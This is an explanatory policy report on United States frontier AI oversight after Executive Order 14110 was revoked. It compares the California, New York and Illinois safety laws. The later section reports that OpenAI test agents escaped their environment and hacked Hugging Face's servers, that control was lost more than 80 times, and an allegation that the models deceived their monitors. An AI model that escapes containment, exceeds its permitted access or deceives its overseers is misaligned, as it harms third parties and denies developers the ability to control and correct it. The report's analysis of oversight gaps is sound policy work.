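# Future paths for United States AI safety oversight after federal rules are withdrawn

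## Which federal rules were withdrawn, and what was left?

Oversight of frontier AI means setting rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models, finding out what those models can do, and stepping in when one is dangerous. No single body does this work in the United States, and Congress has never assigned it by law. Between October 2023 and January 2025, the nearest thing to a national system was an executive order from President Joe Biden telling the Commerce Department to collect safety-test results from developers. President Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

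Several states have since passed their own laws, AI companies publish their own safety rules, and the European Union regulates models through its AI Act. The federal government also returned to the subject in June 2026, when the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) called for a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to some models. The federal government gave up less in 2025 than people often assume, so these measures have less to replace.

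### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. This breadth worries officials because a model that is good at biology and programming may also help a novice make a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid.

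What counts as "most capable of its time" keeps changing and is hard to write into law, so American lawmakers use the amount of arithmetic used to train a model as a stand-in. During training, software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, also called weights) until the model predicts its training data well. Each adjustment takes additions and multiplications, which engineers can count. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

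The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls and surveys of defense-related industry, proposed rules for counting training operations in the Federal Register (2024). Multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, and "training" includes later fine-tuning as well as the initial training on raw data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word): two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with 500 billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 33 trillion tokens (6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26).

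The number of operations used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. A developer with better methods can get the same ability from fewer operations, and a specialized model can be hazardous well below the threshold. Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data. Counting operations is still useful because a company can do it before there is a model to test. States have kept this approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the high compute thresholds in state bills to Biden's order.

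### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It fills 36 pages and covers workers, civil rights, privacy, the government's own use of AI and much else. The part that put duties on frontier developers takes up about one page.

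The order targeted "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to the released version.

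The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing such models or showed an intent to. The companies had to describe their current and planned training, say who owned and held the weights and how they were protected, and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find the harm it can do. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total power. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the 10^26 and 10^23 thresholds determined which models were covered, and a cluster was covered if it had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. At that rate, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

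The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president steer industry for the national defense. One of its sections allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of the industrial base. The reporting section gave officials no power to block a release and set no score that a model had to reach. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was to write guidance on testing. Until it did, a company had to report the results of any tests it had chosen to run on a short list of dangers, and a company that had run none had no results to report.

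Most of the remaining safety provisions were instructions from the president to his own agencies.

| Provision | Who had to act | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on training, weights and red-team results | Developers of models above the thresholds | Binding, once Commerce asked |
| Reports on large computing clusters | Anyone acquiring, building or holding one | Binding, once Commerce asked |
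| Reports on foreign customers who train large models in American clouds | Commerce, which had to propose a rule | None until a rule became final |
| Guidelines for secure development and red-teaming | NIST | Voluntary |
| Tools to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats | Energy Department | None directly |
| Yearly reviews of AI risks to critical infrastructure | Agencies that regulate those industries | None directly |

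AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* among documents that apply mainly to the government rather than the private sector.

Even the binding part never became a final rule. On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed making the survey a standing requirement, under which companies would report every quarter on work planned for the next six months and then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The law firm Hinckley Allen wrote in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI in Absence of Federal Legislation* that companies that failed to comply would risk civil and criminal penalties, and it expected a final rule within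 months. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the requirement only as a proposal.

In the same Federal Register notice, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and wrote that the operations threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". In 2024, the duty therefore applied mostly to plans for future models. The bureau expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced.

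### How the withdrawal happened

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Order 14110 is item 59 on its list of 78 Biden orders and memoranda. In the statement of purpose, Trump criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy but does not mention AI.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its text refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", so the revocation came earlier, although people sometimes credit it to this order. The new order required three White House officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "AI dominance". The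 Office of Management and Budget had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the president's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

Both of Trump's orders contain a standard clause that preserves any authority an agency holds by law. This includes the authority for the 2024 survey, which comes from the Defense Production Act. As long as Congress keeps that act in force, a president could order the survey again without new legislation.

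The AI Safety Institute, which tested frontier models at NIST with their developers' consent, survived under another name. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI stays within NIST, signs voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI cannot issue regulations itself, as the law firm Steptoe noted in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, though its findings could lead other agencies to write some.

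Observers disagreed about what the new name meant. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and competition. MacKenzie seems to have been closer about the daily work, because the testing agreements continued and more companies have since signed them. But Carvao had reason to see a change in emphasis. In his statement, Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". His examples did not include evasion of human control, one of the three dangers named in Biden's order.

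AI safety returned as a research subject in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of 23 July 2025. The plan (full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", but also recommends a good deal of safety work. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate frontier systems for national-security risks in partnership with their developers. The Pentagon's research agency would start a program on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and on methods of keeping AI systems under control. Agencies would recruit leading AI researchers, build test facilities and add AI to their plans for responding to security incidents.

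In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on testing and warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. A year later, the CSIS researchers still found few concrete details about its implementation. The plan placed no duty on any developer.

### What stayed in force

Before January 2025, federal oversight consisted of one compulsory survey, a rule still in draft, and many tasks assigned to agencies, so the United States did not repeal a full safety regime that month. The White House partly concedes this in its action plan, which criticizes Order 14110 for having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". But the government did give up its only standing right to know, before release, what the largest developers were training and what their tests had found, just as more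 models were about to reach the threshold.

Ordinary law still applied to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and people harmed by a product can still sue under state liability law. But in its action plan, the administration told officials to review the commission's past investigations and orders for any that "unduly burden AI innovation". These laws are also mostly enforced after harm has occurred, and they don't require a developer to test a model for catastrophic risks before releasing it.

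Export controls, which limit who abroad may buy advanced American chips, also survived. In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a late Biden measure that would have extended them, but the older rules stayed in effect, as the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) explained. In March 2026 Commerce withdrew a later draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). These controls were not written to make American models safer at home.

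The government could also still set terms for the AI models it buys. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), one of three orders released with the action plan directs agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. Those terms have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks, but they show that the government can use its purchasing to set requirements. Statutes also remained, because no executive order can repeal them. One is the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which does not regulate developers but directs the work of federal agencies, as the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) described it.

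That leaves voluntary testing, which matters most for frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release, and by mid-2026 CAISI had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for the public to see how the testing went and did not cover other frontier companies.

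### Five tasks and five paths

It helps to split oversight into five tasks, because a government can be good at one and absent from another.

1. Setting standards: deciding what a careful developer does, as when Biden asked NIST for guidelines on red-teaming.
2. Seeing what developers do, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did with its survey in January 2024.
3. Verifying their claims, which CAISI can do by running its own tests on a model before the company releases it.
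4. Ordering corrections. In June 2026 the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, an episode that the Congressional Research Service suggests Congress look at.
5. Responding to incidents: the action plan, for instance, proposed that federal security officers consult CAISI when an emergency involves AI.

Executive Order 14110 covered the first task through voluntary guidelines and the second for a handful of companies. It gave officials no power to order corrections to a model and offered little on incidents beyond an advisory board. Its revocation therefore affected the second task most. The third task was already voluntary and remained voluntary.

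Much of the argument since then has been about whether states may take up these tasks, which depends on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Suppose Congress required developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours. California could still require a report within 24 hours if the federal rule were a floor, which lets states demand more, but not if it were a ceiling, which forbids them to. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws is an attempt to restrain states without waiting for Congress.

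There are five paths that oversight could take from here, and nothing prevents the country from following more than one at a time.

- On the state-led path, state laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois become the working national standard.
- On the executive path, the president and federal agencies decide model by model, without a statute written for the purpose.
- On the statute path, Congress passes a frontier AI law, as a floor or as a ceiling.
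- On the company-led path, developers' own commitments do most of the work, with private auditors and insurers to back them up.
- On the foreign-rules path, American developers answer mainly to rules that other governments make or that countries agree among themselves.

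## What do California, New York and Illinois require of AI developers?

California, New York and Illinois all require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. In the framework, a developer explains which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. From 2028, Illinois will also require these developers to hire an outside auditor every year. None of the three sets a safety test that a model must pass before release.

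The New York and Illinois laws copy much of California's. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that by June 2026, six months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI, some were increasingly doing so.

### How the states settled on disclosure

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025.

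Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put the group's recommendations into law. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and its opening findings give the case for disclosure. The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but some gave too little information, or information that was hard to compare, and a legal duty would fix that. Incident reports would warn officials of dangers that appear after release, and whistleblower protection would help expose problems.

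The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also began as a stricter bill. The June 2025 version would have barred developers from releasing any model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* lists that version's maximum fines as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

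Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, only after the legislature agreed to change it. She wrote that it lacked "adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the original text with one modeled on California's. The new text removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. New York also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiation with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

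The release ban was probably the biggest loss. Under the current laws, a company may release a model it considers dangerous if its own framework allows this and it doesn't mislead anyone about the risk.

### Which companies and which dangers

The three laws use nearly the same definitions, often word for word. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on this second group.

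A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
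- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information that is already public elsewhere, harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in a company's share price. The second condition also narrows the definition. If a criminal group uses a model to attack a power grid and directs the model at every step, the attack doesn't seem to meet that condition, because humans were supervising the model.

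Some published summaries still describe the old New York bill. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists New York's threshold as 100 people and its minimum computing cost as $100 million. The final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the threshold at 50 people and has no minimum cost.

Critics of the Illinois bill doubted that its definitions would exclude small companies. Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of AI startups called the American Innovators Network, argued that a small company could cross the computing threshold by building on someone else's open model, according to the newspaper group CNHI. He added that the revenue threshold of $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. The revenue test protects startups for now, but the number of companies above it will grow.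 To keep its own definitions current, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update them, though the legislature would have to make any change.

### What developers have to do

The main differences between the laws concern deadlines, audits, whistleblowers and fines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
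| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
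| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws center on a safety framework, in which a large developer must describe how it handles ten matters. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models inside the company. The states don't set the thresholds. The framework is binding because a company that breaks its own framework violates the law. For example, a company that promises to test every new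 model for help with biological weapons, and then skips the test, can face a fine. But a company that promises little has few commitments it can be fined for breaking. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

When a developer releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. For smaller frontier developers, this is a short document covering things like the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The "system cards" that many companies already publish with their models can serve as the report. Every three months, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessments of risk from using their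 models internally.

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve harm that has already happened: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with model weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Developers therefore don't have to report a theft of weights that hurts nobody. The fourth kind, the only one that doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

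California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the reporting employee monthly updates on the investigation. California's SB 53 already required this channel, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an Illinois addition. California's law is arguably stronger, because once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

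Only a state's attorney general can sue for the main fines, which apply only to large developers. The fines are low for these companies, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but these clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services has the power to write regulations, including extra reporting requirements, so the state can tighten some of its rules without passing another law.

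### The Illinois audit

The audit is the biggest addition in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It works as follows.

1. Each year, the developer hires an independent auditor. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The state doesn't license auditors.
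2. The developer gives the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.
3. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the law on frameworks and transparency reports. This includes a detailed look at internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.
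4. The auditor writes a report that explains any material deviations, recommends improvements and describes the methods used. The lead auditor signs it.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general.

Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The law gives officials no clear right to the full text.

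The auditor does not judge whether the framework is good enough or whether the model is safe. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the audit requirement "relatively modest" and notes that nobody can audit a vague promise, such as one that a company "may" consult outside experts. An audit could still catch a company that doesn't do what it publicly says it does, which outsiders currently have little means of checking.

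The bill passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026 and the House 110 to 0 on 27 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress opposed it, mainly because certified auditors, audit methods and agreed safety standards did not yet exist.

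*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, similarly said in committee that he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbor from acting as an auditor. The audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though Kudon called them too expensive for startups without lawyers.

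Legislators answered some of these objections with amendments based on requests from the state's emergency agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the nonprofit Secure AI. The amendments specify who may audit and what the report must contain, and they moved the start from 2027 to 2028. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the audits. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The later date gives both groups about a year and a half to prepare.

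The delay seems reasonable, but someone still has to write auditing standards that suit frontier AI, because the law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Without such standards, two auditors could look at the same company and reach different conclusions.

### One company in three states

Suppose a company based in California earned $600 million in 2026. In January 2027 it starts training a model above the threshold, and on 1 June it releases the model nationwide. At 9 a.m. on 1 September, its staff discover that the model has been deceiving them to avoid monitoring. The deception counts as a critical safety incident but puts nobody in immediate danger.

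| When | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Publish framework | Nothing, unless some of the development happens there | Nothing, unless some of the development happens there |
| By 1 June 2027 | Publish transparency report | Publish framework and transparency report; file disclosure statement | Publish transparency report; file disclosure statement |
| Every three months | Send summary of internal-use risk assessments | The same, once the law applies | The same, once the law applies |
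| After the incident | Report by 16 September | Report by 9 a.m. on 4 September | Report by 9 a.m. on 4 September |
| From 1 January 2028 | No new duty | No new duty | Publish framework; hire an auditor every year |

A company can use one framework and one transparency report for all three states, although Illinois requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable. The disclosure statement names the company's main owners and contacts, and the company also pays a share of the cost of running the New York and Illinois programs. Operating without a statement can cost $1,000 a day in either state.

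If the company didn't report the incident to any of the three states, it would risk a penalty of up to $1 million in each for a first violation, or $3 million in total, which is 0.5 percent of its revenue. If it had earned $400 million instead, it would not need a framework, disclosure statement, quarterly summaries or audit, but it would still have to publish the short transparency report and report the incident.

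The Illinois column depends partly on legal interpretation, because SB 315 has no general effective date. Law firms, including Wilson Sonsini (2026), agree that most of SB 315 applies from 1 January 2027.

### How a few state laws can set a national standard

A developer usually trains one model and offers it online nationwide. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so it applies to any such model released nationally. Complying everywhere is cheaper than avoiding all three laws, which would mean giving up customers in states that are home to about a fifth of Americans. Many of the leading developers are based in California anyway.

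People outside the three states can also read the published documents, and when a company tests a model to comply with New York's law, it tests the same model that people use elsewhere. The three states have already created "what is essentially a national framework", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). CNHI reported that OpenAI cited the effort to create a national standard when it testified for the Illinois bill. OpenAI would benefit from such a standard because it already publishes a framework and would rather not follow different rules in each state.

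Other duties have less effect outside the states that impose them. Incident reports go to the states that require them and are exempt from public-records laws, so officials elsewhere may see them only if one of those states shares them. Employees outside California and Illinois may also find it harder to claim whistleblower protection.

The standard depends on the laws staying compatible. A company can hire an auditor for Illinois without breaking any rule in California or New York, so Kudon overstated the problem in complaining that the Illinois audit had already broken a principle that three states would follow the same framework in the first year. When states add to a common template, the strictest state effectively sets the national standard, as with the 72-hour deadline. That standard would fail if two states made demands that no single model or framework could meet. It would also weaken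 if a duty became so expensive that companies preferred to pay the fine or withhold a model from the state.

Legislators could soon test these limits. Bills are pending in Michigan and Massachusetts, and New York may go beyond the shared template. State Senator Andrew Gounardes's bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would require regulators to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028, so companies could no longer decide for themselves how much to promise. Another bill, FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026), concerns outside checks on whether developers comply. Both New York bills went to a Senate committee in May 2026.

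Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab at the University of Pennsylvania sees the opposite risk, that these "relatively modest" standards will become the long-term norm. Companies that have built their compliance programs around the current standards have a reason to defend them.

Federal law could also override the state standard, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. Even without preemption, all three states let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard instead of their own if state officials approve it. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting. In Illinois, it can cover the entire law, but only if the federal standard also requires outside audits at least as strict as the state's.

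## How well have the state laws worked so far?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. (An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, one action after another.) OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

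The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until 2027, so SB 53 is the only one with a record to judge. It lets outsiders compare what a developer promises with what it publishes. It has been much less useful to state officials when something goes wrong, and California's attorney general relied on older laws when he sued over the Hugging Face attack.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The most detailed official account is the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI in November. It gives one side of a dispute, and a court may reject parts of it.

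According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. They ran on experimental models, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI runs experiments without some of the safeguards in its public products. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

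OpenAI has since told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins days after OpenAI did, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

### Why SB 53 did not cover the attack

The Hugging Face attack resembles some of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53, but most of the four also require serious harm.

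| Kind of incident | What SB 53 requires | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, or tampering with them | Death or bodily injury | No known theft of OpenAI's weights and no known injury |
| Catastrophic risk that has materialized | Harm from an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage | No known harm near that size |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known injury |
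| Model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke deception | Open to argument |

California officials said the attack fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The deception clause is the hardest to rule out. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But Bonta's allegation concerns OpenAI's models in general, and an agent can leave a poorly secured environment without deceiving anyone. OpenAI could also argue that a break-in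 at one company does not show "materially increased catastrophic risk", the law's wording as quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025).

The state's reading of the clause is therefore defensible, though another official could have read it differently. The bigger problem is that the developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies. If it decides that one doesn't, officials may never hear about it. They learned of this attack because OpenAI chose to announce it.

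A formal report might not have told them much either. According to Goodwin, it has to contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk could cover unreleased models, but they aren't accident reports.

Critics had noticed the gap before SB 53 took effect. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) described how lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. One passage was headed "Hacking of code: no harm, no need to report".

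Scott Wiener says Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's stricter bill, in 2024. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that the governor had signed Wiener's SB 53 and that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

Wiener is probably right that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill defined a safety incident by how much it raised the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was injured. It would also have made developers hire outside auditors. But the veto doesn't fully explain the gap, because a disclosure law like SB 53 could also have required companies to report dangerous accidents that hurt nobody.

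New York and Illinois copied California's definitions, so their laws have the same gap. Under California's interpretation, a developer that had a similar accident in 2027 would not have to report it in any of the three states. New York could fix this fastest because its new AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation.

### The Midas Project's complaint

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. The group's argument relies on OpenAI's promises.

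OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires, in May. In it, the company committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

Each tier has its own safeguards. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

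OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal document, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. OpenAI calls the older document the foundation of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices meet particular legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, which the Hugging Face attack had just illustrated.

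The reply doesn't seem to answer the charge, because SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law. If OpenAI preferred its older method, it could have amended the new framework.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, although an auditor with access to internal records could. If it did, it followed that part of its framework, and the dispute is about what it had to publish. Otherwise, it probably broke the framework. If a court counted one violation for each release, OpenAI would have to pay at most $3 million.

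There is no public sign that Bonta has acted on the complaint. But SB 53 made the complaint possible, because a small nonprofit could compare a framework with the documents released alongside three models.

The episode also fits a criticism made before the law took effect. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself had said that the law "does a little, not enough".

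Whistleblowers can help only if they are protected, and SB 53's protections exclude contractors and most employees outside critical safety roles, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer outside the safety team who reported that a company had skipped a promised assessment might therefore be taking a risk.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

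Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after an investigation prompted by the Hugging Face attack. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, Huo reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Boone reported that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. That choice makes sense because Bonta can use the older laws to challenge misleading safety claims and seek court orders, while under SB 53 he can mainly seek low fines. But the older laws contain no rules written for frontier AI, so a judge may have to decide what counts as safe testing. The case could also take years.

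OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

Bonta describes that cooperation very differently. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is right, even a formal investigation by the most populous state has not produced a full list of incidents at one company.

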